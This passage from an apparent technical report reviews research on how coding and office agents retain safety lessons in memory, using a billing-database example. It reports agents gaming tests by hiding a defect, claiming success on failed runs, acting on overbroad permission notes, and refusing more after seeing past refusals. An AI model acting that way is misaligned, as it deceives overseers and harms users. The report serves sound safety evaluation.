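The last two columns use the same library of rules, so the difference between them comes from checking and repair, which lowered violations by 15–16 points on ClawArena and by less than three on MemoryArena. On MemoryArena, the text of the rules alone had already produced most of the reduction.

Violations stayed high on ClawArena partly because breaking one preference counts as much as breaking five. Many rules also had no check. In a separate test, the system couldn't reliably judge 19 of 31 rules from what it could observe, and only 8 of the other 12 received a check that passed validation. The system also missed a larger share of the relevant rules as the library grew, selecting 93.3% of them from a library of 47 rules but 80.0% from one of 497.

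Two of TellOnce's design choices suit preferences but would be dangerous for the billing rule. It tells the agent to put the user's current instructions, such as "clear out old tables", ahead of learned rules. And when a check lacks the evidence to judge an action, as it might well for `python cleanup.py`, the system gives a reminder and lets the action proceed. For a safety lesson, the harness should hold any action it can't judge.

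### Whether a repaired mistake stays repaired

TellOnce leaves the model unchanged. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, tried to train the lesson into the model. In their method, Self-Direction, an agent that fails a task reviews what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour. It then uses them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the harness can load or remove. When the agent later fails a similar task, the harness loads the adapter and the agent tries again.

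In October 2026 they reported a test of this on 185 tasks that an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B had previously failed. The agent faced each task three more times and could make up to two full attempts each time. With adapters, it solved 35 tasks (18.9%) at all three encounters, compared with 18 (9.7%) for an agent that only retried. With adapters, 67.3% of the repairs that worked at the first encounter still worked at the third, compared with 42.9% for retrying.

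A repair was therefore more likely to last, but the agent still failed at least once on 150 of the 185 tasks. GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, accounted for 13 of the 17 extra tasks. Of the 44 command-line tasks, the agent solved seven at every encounter with the adapters and six with retrying.

These results are weak evidence that lessons work better when stored in weights than in text. On GAIA, the full method recovered 27.7% of failed tasks, and a text file of lessons recovered 18.1%. However, seven of the method's 28 recoveries came from a final retry without an adapter. Each adapter also took about eight minutes of GPU time to make, and an engineer can't read it to check whether it contains the right rule.

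The unchanged model always makes the first attempt, and the adapter loads only if that attempt fails. This protects the model's existing abilities and works well for a research question, which the agent can answer again. The timing is worse for a safety lesson, because in the reporting database example the failed first attempt deletes the invoices before the adapter loads.

### From reminders to refusals

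A plain reminder is the easiest way to encourage compliance, but also the least effective. In the reconstruction of the email deletion incident, agents sometimes deleted messages without permission even when the user's constraint was restated.

Placing a directive next to the decision does more to get the agent to follow it. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with requiring proof. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out nine programming tasks in each of four setups.

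| Setup | Rules followed |
|---|---|
| Rules in an instruction file | 51% |
| The agent also marks each step of its plan as complete | 55% |
| The system also writes the relevant rules into each step | 68% |
| The agent must also prove that it followed them before moving on | 80% |

The full system helped most with rules about how to work, such as asking for confirmation before a destructive action. Agents followed 35% of these rules with the file alone and 87% with the full system. The billing rule is one of them. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents can learn many coding rules from the existing code, but not a requirement to ask first.

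The full system used about four times as many tokens, and each task ran only once per setup. The agent also supplies its own proof, and if that proof is missing, the system only refuses to mark the step as complete. An agent could therefore delete a table before it has to prove that it asked. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on ClawArena, ZORO did about as badly as having no memory. That may be because it had to learn its rules from corrections there, whereas Ma and colleagues gave it rules that people had already written.

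A program can check whether the agent followed a lesson, instead of relying on the agent's account. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turned instruction files into executable checks, some of which intercept commands before they run. With these checks, 88.3% of 300 software tasks ended with no violations, compared with 67.0% when the agent only had the rules in its context. The comparison favours the new system, because Sharma scored both versions with the checks that had guided it. Reviewers agreed with 82.8% of a sample of flagged violations, so roughly one in six was a false alarm.

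The strongest option is to have the tool reject any call that breaks the rule. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) examined rules for three specialised agents that handled airline bookings, a car's controls and medical records. When the rules were only in the prompt, agents broke code-enforceable rules in 20–78% of runs. On the airline tasks, upgrading from GPT-4o to GPT-5 reduced the rate from 52% to 20%. When the tools rejected forbidden calls, the rate was zero by design.

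Agents completed at least as many tasks with these refusals as without them. Hong and colleagues think this is because an error message that explains the rule lets the agent look for a permitted way to finish. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements they examined (74%), and 95% of those needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool's inputs or asking the user to confirm. Code could probably enforce a smaller share of the requirements for a general coding agent, which can reach the same table through many commands.

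| Option | Cost | How the lesson can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | A few dozen tokens | The model ignores it |
| Directive near the decision | A trigger or planning step that puts it there | The model reads it and carries on |
| Required check | About four times the tokens in ZORO; runs about 29% longer in ContextCov; false alarms | The check is wrong, lacks evidence or comes after the harm |
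| Refusal by the tool | Engineering work, upkeep and the user's time for approvals | The agent reaches the same result by another route |

### Lessons that cannot become permissions

An agent has little need to remember the billing rule if its tools enforce it. Once the agent's account can't change "reporting", the tables are safe from that account even if every copy of the note disappears. Hong and colleagues suggest that developers could then remove such a rule from the prompt to save space, or keep it so that the agent doesn't waste time on forbidden calls. They did not test which works better.

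Other lessons can become permissions only in part, or not at all.

| Lesson | What software can enforce | What the agent must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before changing "reporting" | Read-only access; changes need the user's approval | Explain what the change would affect |
| Never edit a migration that has run | Lock the file after the migration | Write a new migration |
| Don't email the supplier's old inbox | Block the address | Find the right one |
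| Look up what depends on a system before changing it | Require a list of dependent systems | Notice what the list omits and judge what matters |
| Don't reveal personal information | Block known formats, such as card numbers | Recognise a person from a description |
| Don't present a guess as a fact | Very little | Know which statements are guesses |

Hong and colleagues found four kinds of rule that code could not enforce: rules about tone, rules against making things up, some rules about the order of a procedure, and rules that need common sense. *What Can Be Enforced?* makes a similar distinction in theory.

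*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) uses an email and payments assistant as its example. Software can reliably check some of the assistant's rules, but only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains personal information.

The rules left for memory may also be the ones models follow least well. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared a conversational agent's behaviour with its instructions. The agent followed rules that can be checked by counting, such as length limits, but none of the rules about how to behave, such as when to challenge the person it was talking to.

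A permission also depends on someone knowing it is needed. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that look proper but break an organisation's policy because the deciding fact isn't in the agent's context. No one could tell from the name "reporting" that the database feeds live billing. The team could restrict access only after learning this from the user's correction. Customers have started to use the server called "test", but it has no such restriction yet. Until someone adds one, the agent's best protection is the broader lesson to look up what depends on a system before changing it.

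### Protecting the reporting database

Even a good required check leaves too much risk for the billing rule. With ZORO's full system, agents still failed to follow 13% of the rules about how to work, and breaking the billing rule once could delete the company's invoices. The team should therefore combine a refusal with the weaker options.

1. Give the agent a database account that can read "reporting" but not change it. This also stops "cleanup.py" if the script uses that account. If the script's settings file contains a more powerful password, the team must replace that password and keep the new one where the agent's programs can't read it.
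2. Send every proposed change through a separate tool that shows the user the exact command and runs it only after the user approves. The approval should come directly from the user, since a model can wrongly report that the user agreed, and it should cover only that command.
3. Put the lesson in both the refusal and the approval request. A user who is thinking about a slow dashboard might approve "delete old tables" without a second thought, but would probably stop at "This database feeds live billing, and this command deletes invoices_2023."
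4. Tell the agent that stopping to ask is an acceptable way to end the task. An instruction to continue until everything is finished creates the kind of pressure that raised violations in Lee and colleagues' tests.

If the team can't change the account yet, the harness should hold every matching command until it has a record of the user's answer, even if the model submits the same command again.

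## Keeping lessons to the cases they fit

Pinning, triggers and required checks make the billing rule hard to miss, but they do the same for a lesson that is wrong, out of date or meant for a different case. Suppose that a month after the billing correction, the agent is deleting temporary files and keeps asking about each one, so the user types "go ahead, no need to check with me". If the agent saves this as "the user does not want to confirm deletions", its store holds a permission that contradicts the billing rule. A request to clear out old tables resembles the permission more closely than the rule.

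### How a small permission spreads

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this in *The Memory Trap*. Agents did 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note. In a new session, with the note in its context, the agent got a simulated task with much higher stakes, such as a large payment run. An action counted as unsafe if the agent took it without first asking the user or running a check that would have revealed a problem.

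Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in under 1% of episodes. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66–81% of episodes and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the kind of task. A model compared 599 notes with the original instructions and rated 93% of the notes as broader.

An agent can overgeneralise when it writes a note or when it acts on one. The researchers separated the two by giving some agents the raw transcript, which keeps the original scope. These agents still acted unsafely in 10–60% of episodes, so better-worded notes would solve only part of the problem. A note's breadth also didn't reliably predict how much harm it caused, so a person can't find the dangerous notes just by reading them.

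Lessons that call for more care can also be applied where they don't fit. After users complained about feedback that had let errors through, the agents' notes led four of five Claude models to report flaws in 46–65% of sound arguments, up from at most 4%. In another experiment, agents properly updated ten out-of-date software tests, then came across correct tests that had caught a broken safeguard. With its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test to hide the defect in 82% of episodes, compared with 3% without memory.

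Liang and colleagues designed the autonomy scenarios to provoke failures and loaded every note automatically, so the rates don't measure how often a search would bring up such a note in normal use.

### What happens as memories accumulate

Ordinary memories can also make an agent less safe, even when none of them is a bad lesson. This is hard to measure because an agent's work changes over time along with its memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations mounted with or without memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive.

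They therefore kept the test fixed and changed only the memory. They built a store from the first 200 interactions, froze it and ran 40 test requests, called probes. They repeated this with 400 interactions, 600 and so on. The probes never entered the store, and they also ran each one with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the system had retrieved.

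This method separates retrieving risky content from acting on it. In one case, an email thread contained a corrected postal code and a request for the agent to confirm the address. The search returned the old address, which created the risk, and the agent then used it despite the correction in the thread. A search filter could have kept the old address out of the results, but preventing the agent from using it once retrieved would have required the model to trust the newer information.

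In two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, the violation rate rose to about 30–50% for memory designs that searched widely through old records, but stayed at around 10–20% for a short-term memory that favoured recent ones. Shuffling the interactions left most of the rise in place, so what was stored mattered more than its order. Designs that often retrieved summaries also tended to do worse, because a summary can merge details from separate cases.

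The stress test used requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot, so its rates don't estimate how often agents fail in practice. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. A short memory wouldn't fix the billing system, because it would soon lose the billing rule.

The researchers also tested OpenClaw and a similar agent platform, SecLaw. Each of 20 probes involved a workflow note that the agent had written earlier and that could expose passwords or keys if followed carelessly. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated memories. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent pointed out the problem. The risky note was the same each time, so the added memories must have caused the increase. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra text diluted the safety instructions and made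 handling credentials seem routine, but they did not test these explanations separately.

For the office agents, they also built a monitor that checks search results before the model answers. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar. Its F1 scores were only 0.69 and 0.57, which implies roughly half of its warnings were false alarms.

### Popular lessons that are wrong

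*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM uses in its products. The agent extracts short lessons from its past tasks, merges near-duplicates into guidelines and counts how many lessons support each one. One guideline with high support was that when a service returns results a page at a time, the agent should keep requesting pages until one contains fewer items than the page limit.

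This works only if the agent knows the limit on items per page. On one task, which it had solved without any memory, the agent assumed the limit was 20, when the default was 5. The first page held five items, so the agent concluded that it was the last page and missed everything after it.

The team reworded the guideline by hand to tell the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty. The agent then solved the task, and its success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%. That gain is about four tasks, and the team treats differences of fewer than five as noise, so solving the original task is better evidence that the new wording worked.

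Support counts how often an agent has learned a lesson, but those occasions may all share a condition that nobody wrote down. After 50 harmless clean-ups elsewhere, "old tables are safe to delete" would have far more support than the billing rule, which comes from a single correction. In a related problem, agents could come to treat risky behaviour as normal when *MemEvoBench* (2026) gave them memories that presented it as common.

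Deleting a wrong lesson may not remove its effects. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. An agent acts on a faulty rule, stores a record of the task and later draws a new rule from that record. For example, an agent that believes tables are unused after 90 days might delete some, log the job as a success and later conclude that regular clean-ups work well. If someone deletes the first rule, the log and the second rule remain.

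They compared four kinds of memory over ten rounds of simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments, using three open-weight models.

| What the agent kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| Records of past tasks | 53.5% |
| Rules inferred from those records | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with guidance written for each task and then discarded | 59.9% |

In all four comparisons that changed only whether the agent stored or discarded its guidance, discarding it worked better. The gap ranged from 3 points (96.0% against 92.7%) to 28 points (54.7% against 26.7%).

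The evidence for the cycle itself is weaker. In most of the settings examined, rules derived from suspect rules were more often suspect too, but difficult tasks could have produced both the original suspect rules and the later ones. In a separate test on 30 tasks, deliberately wrong skills lowered success only from 23% to 20%, a difference of one task.

IBM also found that stored rules can help. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 89.3% of tasks with all 191 of IBM's guidelines, up from 79.8%. Those guidelines came from one set of training tasks, while the agents in the other study kept learning from their own work for ten rounds. This may explain why the results disagree. A sensible policy is to keep what the user said and treat the agent's own generalisations as provisional, with links to the records they came from.

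### Lessons that go out of date

A true lesson can become false without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later reports a broken leg. The user doesn't mention cycling the second time, but an assistant should stop planning bike commutes. In 400 similar scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among existing models and memory systems, responding correctly 55.2% of the time.

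The researchers examined one memory system, LightMem. When new information arrived, the outdated memory was among the three it retrieved in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those memories for updating. The researchers' own prototype instead marks each affected memory as current, stale, replaced or unknown when the new information arrives. On a benchmark by the same team, this raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The prototype scored only 32–43% when a request mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one, and most requests to a working agent would mention neither.

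### Removing a bad memory

A user who notices a bad memory would naturally tell the agent that it was wrong. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is enough, using a benchmark first published in July 2026. In the first chat, a user makes a doubtful claim, such as that throwing belongings away is never right. In a fresh session, the user makes neutral requests, such as for a decluttering guide. Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, later answers relied on the claim 68.1% of the time when the agent had saved it and 35.6% of the time when it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% it left out where the claim came from.

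The team tried several remedies with one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows failure rates for later questions on the same subject after two turns of correction.

| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent is told to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

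Asking for an edit worked better than taking the claim back and lowered failures to about the level of runs in which the agent had saved nothing. But about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two turns of such requests, so someone should open the store and check that the note has changed.

Distrusting every note worked best here, but Mao and colleagues did not measure how it affects an agent's use of true notes. An agent that treats the billing rule as unverified may be more likely to ignore it.

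### Generalising from a few corrections

An agent that never generalises will repeat its mistake in every new setting, but if it generalises from a single case, it may turn a misunderstanding into a general rule. In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise for guardrails, which are models that allow or refuse an agent's actions. LiSA leaves the guardrail unchanged and builds a memory from the mistakes that users report.

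1. A language model turns the reports into broad policies, such as one that allows people in confidential jobs to share public information.
2. Where similar cases have received opposite answers, the system writes narrower local rules. Coworkers might be allowed to share details for routine coordination, for example, but not a client's insurance information without a need to know.
3. The system withholds each broad policy until enough evidence supports it. Local rules apply immediately, because they exist to mark exceptions.

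For a policy with s supporting reports and c contradicting ones, the third step calculates:

confidence = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each possible accuracy of the policy is, given the reports. By default, the guardrail receives the policy only if its confidence is at least 0.55. When no reports contradict the policy (c = 0), the formula reduces to 0.05 raised to the power 1/(s + 1), where s is the number of supporting reports. One report gives 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61, so an uncontradicted policy needs five reports to reach the threshold. A simple accuracy score would be 100% after the first report.

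The researchers simulated five to ten days of use with two privacy datasets and one about harmful agent behaviour. At the end of each day, the system received the right answers only for the cases it had got wrong. The table shows the final scores on separate cases. Each score is the average of the F1 for allowing and the F1 for refusing. For the last column, they reversed a random 20% of the reports.

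| Guardrail | Accurate reports | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Broad policies only | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA without the confidence threshold | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

The threshold made little difference when the reports were accurate but a large difference when many were wrong. With accurate reports, removing the local rules lowered the score to 0.931, so most of LiSA's advantage in that case came from recording exceptions. Real users would report fewer of the mistakes, and their reporting errors would be less random than those in the test.

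Applying the threshold to every lesson would be dangerous, because the user corrected the agent about billing only once, and that rule is a direct instruction that should take effect immediately. A generalisation from it, such as "ask before changing any database", can wait for more evidence. The lesson to look up what depends on a system has only two corrections behind it, but the agent can start using it now because a lookup takes little effort and blocks nothing. Lessons that permit an action should need the most evidence. Kim and colleagues allow separate thresholds for allowing and refusing, although their tests did not show how well these control the balance between the two.

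### A missed lesson or a needless stop

When the agent isn't sure whether a lesson applies, stopping to ask is worthwhile if:

p × h > s

Here p is the chance that going ahead would cause the harm, h is the size of the harm, and s is the cost of stopping. Suppose a stop costs $5 of the user's time. For the billing rule, with the invented harm of $20,000 used earlier, the agent should stop if the chance is above one in 4,000. For the supplier's old inbox, where a mistake costs $30, it should stop only if the chance is above one in six. Each lesson therefore needs its own threshold. A general instruction to be more careful would mostly replace missed lessons with false alarms, as it did in TriggerBench.

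Frequent stops do more harm than the formula implies, because they make users less attentive and past refusals can make an agent refuse more. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B at first refused none of a set of legitimate tasks, but refused 14.8% of them once its context included 20 examples of refusals. The effect varied by model, and Qwen3-30B-A3B refused only 0.8%. A harness should avoid saving needless stops as examples to follow.

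Better lessons can reduce false refusals without letting more harmful requests through. *Membrane* (2026) tested a safety memory on two sets of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. The memory cut false refusals by more than 40%, while the share of harmful requests blocked barely changed, from 89.5% to 89.7%.

### When the reporting database stops feeding billing

A team can maintain its lessons with five habits.

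1. **State the scope and exceptions.** This matters most for permissions. "No need to confirm temporary files during the clean-up on 2 April" can't excuse a change to a database.
2. **Record the source and date.** For a broader lesson, the source is the set of corrections behind it.
3. **Let a later correction replace an earlier one, but only where both cover the same case and the person has the authority to change it.** According to Jayaram and colleagues, Anthropic's "dreaming" feature, which tidies agents' memories, settles contradictions in favour of the most recent value. By date alone, "no need to check with me" would override the billing rule.
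4. **Test near-miss cases.** These differ from the original case in one detail that changes the right answer.
5. **Retire lessons that no longer hold.** Take them out of use, but keep a dated copy where ordinary searches won't return it.

Suppose the user mentions in September that billing now runs from a new database called "ledger". The agent should mark the old rule as uncertain, keep following it and ask the user whether it still applies. An engineer should also check the connections to "reporting" over a full billing cycle, because a monthly job may still use it.

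The original reason for a rule may no longer apply while some of the danger remains. Here the user replies that "reporting" no longer feeds billing but still holds the only copy of old invoices, and that "ledger" needs the protection "reporting" had. The agent then writes one rule for "ledger" and a narrower one for the invoice tables, and marks the original rule as replaced.

The team has to update every copy of the old rule: the pinned sentence, the trigger, the list that the harness restores after compaction, and the database permissions. It should protect "ledger" before it loosens any restrictions on "reporting". Then it can test a few near-miss cases.

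| Proposed action | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an unused dashboard table in "reporting" | Ask | Go ahead |
| Delete "invoices_2023" in "reporting" | Ask | Ask |
| Read a table in "reporting" | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Change a table in "ledger" | No rule yet | Ask |
| Read a table in "ledger" | No rule yet | Go ahead |

If the agent still asks about the dashboard table, a copy of the old rule is probably still active somewhere. If it changes "ledger" without asking, the team removed the old protection before the new one was working.

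## Testing whether a lesson carries over

To test the billing correction, an evaluator can put the agent in a situation that needs its rule, without mentioning the rule, and record what the agent does. Asking the agent whether it has any rules about the reporting database is a poor test, because a model that recalls a fact when asked may still not bring it up when it matters, as Zhang and colleagues found with their matched questions.

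### Running the test

A developer or auditor should use a copy of the system with invented data, so that a failed trial destroys nothing.

1. **Teach the lesson once.** Let the agent change a table in the copied "reporting" database, correct it in a user's ordinary words, and let it save whatever it normally would.
2. **End the session.** Start a new one with an empty context window. Remove the old session logs too, unless the agent could read them in normal use.
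3. **Add unrelated work.** Run enough sessions for compaction and any clean-up routines to take place.
4. **Present a situation that needs the lesson, without naming it.** "Clear out old tables so the dashboard loads faster" will do.
5. **Check what happened to the database.** The agent passes if it asked the user before changing anything.
6. **Reset everything.** Restore the database and the memory store, so that notes from one trial can't help in the next.

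A tester who skips the first step and pastes a well-written note into the store could make an agent look better than it is. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Experience Rot* that a similar shortcut badly distorted their results. Six models used small calendar, task and mail services whose interfaces had silently changed since an earlier task. In one case, a field called "attendees" had become "guests", and a call with the old name went through but stored an event with no participants. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves succeeded 46% of the time after such changes. When the researchers wrote the earlier task for them and included a step that checked the stored result, the agents copied the check and succeeded 88% of the time.

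The request in step 4 must not hint at the lesson. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) contrasts the question "What messaging platform does the team use?" with an instruction to post an update in the team's channel. Both require the same fact, but only the question shows the agent that it should look for that fact. The paper also avoids phrases such as "the way I usually do it", which would prompt the agent to look for a stored preference.

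In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested the same facts with direct questions and with tasks, such as drafting an email to "my gym". Accuracy was lower on the tasks across the memory systems they tried, so they treat scores on direct questions as a rough upper bound. Most of the failed replies still looked complete. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with complete documentation, agents told the user the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs. Step 5 therefore relies on the database rather than the agent's report.

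One request tests only one route to the accident. The team should repeat the test with harder versions, changing one thing at a time.

| What to vary | Easy version | Hard version | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Delete the old tables in reporting" | "Make the dashboard load faster" | The search depends on shared words |
| Delay | The next session | After 40 sessions and several clean-ups | The system lost, rewrote or demoted the record |
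| Store size | 50 records | 5,000 records, many about databases | Similar notes crowd out the rule |
| Competing requests | One request | The same request, plus last month's traffic figures | The agent loses track of the rule while busy |

Some failures appear only past a threshold, so a test with a nearly empty store can miss them. When Zhu and colleagues kept revising a fact, a plain search over the raw history did worse once there were more versions of the fact than the search could return.

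### Controls and cases for silence

The team also needs a control agent, with the same model, harness and store but without the lesson. If the control asks before deleting tables in 90 of 100 trials and the taught agent does so in 92, the lesson has made little difference.

A control group can also show that memory is harming performance. In one part of *Experience Rot*, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 or 4 was the highest. Agents with no experience of the service succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with up-to-date experience succeeded in all of them, and agents with outdated experience succeeded in 23%. Without the group that had no experience, a developer might have concluded that the tasks were just difficult.

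Rathi and colleagues build this comparison into every test. They revise or drop a test unless an agent passes twice with the relevant history and fails twice without it. Two runs are a weak filter, because an agent that gets a task right half the time without the history will still fail both runs a quarter of the time. The filter also removes tasks that agents handle well without memory, so the score measures how well memory works and is a poor measure of the agent's overall safety.

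A damaged version of the lesson is a useful third condition. *StateWise* (2026) describes 150 cases run with one memory record correct, corrupted or removed. The corrupted record led to more failed tasks and unsafe actions. Removing it reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed. For the billing rule, the damaged version could be the vague "Be careful with the reporting database".

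Other trials should use near-miss cases, such as reading a table in "reporting", to check that the agent stays silent when the rule doesn't apply. Li and colleagues included no such cases in the InMind benchmark, and they acknowledge that an agent could warn too often without losing points. *MemSyco-Bench* does include some, such as factual questions that a user's stored preferences should not influence. The team should report missed lessons and false alarms separately, because a single average can hide the fact that an agent asks about everything.

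### Finding the link that failed

If the taught agent deletes the tables, the team can find out why with five checks, using copies of the system saved just before the failed request.

| Check | What a bad result means | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the store | The rule is missing or incomplete, so writing or storage failed | Loss of the lesson before the request |
| Ask for the lesson directly | The system can't produce the rule even with an obvious cue | An unreadable record or a search that never works |
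| Log what entered the context, and when | The rule was absent or came too late, so retrieval failed | A failure of search or timing |
| Insert the exact rule by hand before the command | The agent still deletes the tables, so better search alone won't help | A model that can't follow the rule in this situation |
| Compare many trials with the control | The two agents behave alike, so the lesson has no visible effect | General caution as the whole explanation |

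A copy of the memory store from just after the correction helps with the first check. If the rule is complete in that copy but missing now, the agent wrote it properly and a later process removed or changed it.

The result of the direct question is the easiest to misread, because the question may retrieve a record that the user's real request would not. The question should also go to a separate copy of the agent, because asking it puts the rule into the conversation and could change what the agent does next.

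Logs are necessary even when the agent behaves correctly. In one InMind run, a plain search returned the right fact for only one of the 125 tasks, yet the model answered 12 correctly, so it reached at least 11 of those answers without using the stored fact.

Inserting the rule alone makes the fourth check easier than real use, where the rule arrives among other notes. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by including competing information when they simulate perfect retrieval. They measure accuracy under three conditions: the agent's own memory, a perfect search of the agent's own store, and a perfect context taken from the original history. The differences give three kinds of error:

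use error = 1 − accuracy with perfect context

write error = accuracy with perfect context − accuracy with perfect search

search error = accuracy with perfect search − accuracy with the agent's own memory

Here "write error" includes anything later lost in the store. Zhu and colleagues say these figures point to a likely stage and don't give an exact account of causes.

Two single runs can differ by chance. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines cases in which an agent solved a task three times without memory and then failed with it. Even then, the reviewer can blame the memory only if the transcript contains specific evidence, such as reasoning that refers to a stored item. If the taught agent deletes the tables once and the control doesn't, the team should read the transcript and run more trials before concluding that the note did harm.

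### A worked calculation

The checks also give a success rate for each link in the four-link chain from correction to behaviour. Suppose the team runs 1,000 trials, with these invented results:

| Link | Trials that reached it | Trials that passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the lesson | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 |
| The store keeps it | 950 | 760 | 0.80 |
| The lesson enters the context in time | 760 | 380 | 0.50 |
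| The agent follows it | 380 | 266 | 0.70 |

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.266

The agent retrieves the lesson and follows it in about 27% of trials. Raising the retrieval rate to 0.90 would increase that figure to 48%, while raising the compliance rate to 0.90 would increase it to 34%. Even perfect compliance would give only 38%, because the agent retrieves the lesson in just 380 trials.

Each rate counts only the trials that succeeded at the previous link. If the team divided the 266 successes by all 1,000 trials, it would get a compliance rate of 0.27 and blame the model for failures that happened in the store or the search. Raising one rate can also lower another. A search that returns more notes will find the billing rule more often, but the extra notes may make the model less likely to follow it. The team should rerun the test after any repair instead of relying on the predicted 48%.

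Zhu and colleagues' formulas can mislead a team deciding what to fix first. If we count only successes that come through the lesson, accuracy would be 70% with perfect context, 53% with perfect search and 27% with the agent's own memory. That makes the use error 30 points, the search error 27 and the write error 17. Improving retrieval is the better fix even though the use error is largest, because the 30 points apply to an agent that always has the rule in view, and this agent rarely does.

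The calculation so far doesn't account for agents behaving safely without the lesson. Suppose the control agent asks before deleting tables in 30% of trials. The taught agent should then also ask in about 30%, or 186, of the 620 trials in which it never received the rule.

| | Now | Retrieval at 0.90 | Compliance at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success through the lesson | 26.6% | 47.9% | 34.2% |
| Safe although the lesson never arrived | 18.6% | 9.5% | 18.6% |
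| All safe trials | 45.2% | 57.4% | 52.8% |
| Points above the control | 15.2 | 27.4 | 22.8 |

The lesson accounts for about 15 points of the 45% that an auditor would record from the final behaviour alone, because some agents that followed the rule would have asked anyway. Without correcting for those agents, the auditor might credit the lesson with all 45 points. Effective retention makes the same correction for compaction. Improving retrieval still helps more than improving compliance, but the difference shrinks from 14 points to 5 because some of the trials in which better retrieval recovers the lesson were already safe.

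### What 100 clean trials can prove

Suppose the team repairs the system and the agent then passes 100 trials in a row. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

A system that fails 3% of the time will still complete 100 trials without a failure about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). After 100 clean trials, the team can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3% by the usual 95% standard, but not lower ones. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials.

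For the billing rule, a 3% failure rate is still high. Using the earlier invented figures of five relevant sessions in every 1,000 and $20,000 of harm per failure, it would cost an average of $3,000 per 1,000 sessions. This is another reason to protect the database with permissions, which a team can verify without running thousands of conversations.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. A hundred repeats of the dashboard request show how the agent handles that request, but provide little evidence of how it would handle a request to restore a backup. Xu and colleagues allow for this when they calculate their margins of error. They resample their tasks at random 10,000 times, keeping the runs of each task together, and measure how much the result varies. A team with ten requests and ten runs of each should do the same, because its evidence may be much weaker than evidence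 from 100 independent trials.

Small samples also make repairs hard to compare. With 100 trials of each version, chance could easily produce a difference as large as 27% versus 34%.

### Where memory systems fail

Several research teams have used similar methods to find out which step is weakest in existing systems. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, March 2026) tested all nine combinations of three ways of writing memories and three ways of searching them, using 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, the benchmark about long conversations. GPT-5-mini answered each question using five retrieved records.

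| What the system stored | Keyword search | Embedding search | Both, then reranked by a model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation, three turns at a time | 59.2% | 77.9% | 81.1% | 72.7% |
| Extracted facts | 49.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 66.3% |
| A summary of each session | 62.7% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 68.7% |
| Average | 57.1% | 73.4% | 77.2% | |

Average accuracy varied by 20 points across search methods, from 57.1% to 77.2%, but by only about 6 points across the three ways of writing memories. Yuan and colleagues say that the way memories are written changes accuracy by 3–8 points for any one search method, although in their results the difference reaches 13 points with keyword search. Raw text, which takes no model calls to store, did best with the other two search methods.

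The paper concludes that developers should improve retrieval before they make the writing of memories more sophisticated. But most of the 20-point spread comes from the poor results of keyword search alone. For a team that already uses embedding search, adding keywords and a reranker gained about 4 points on average, while storing raw text instead of summaries gained 8.

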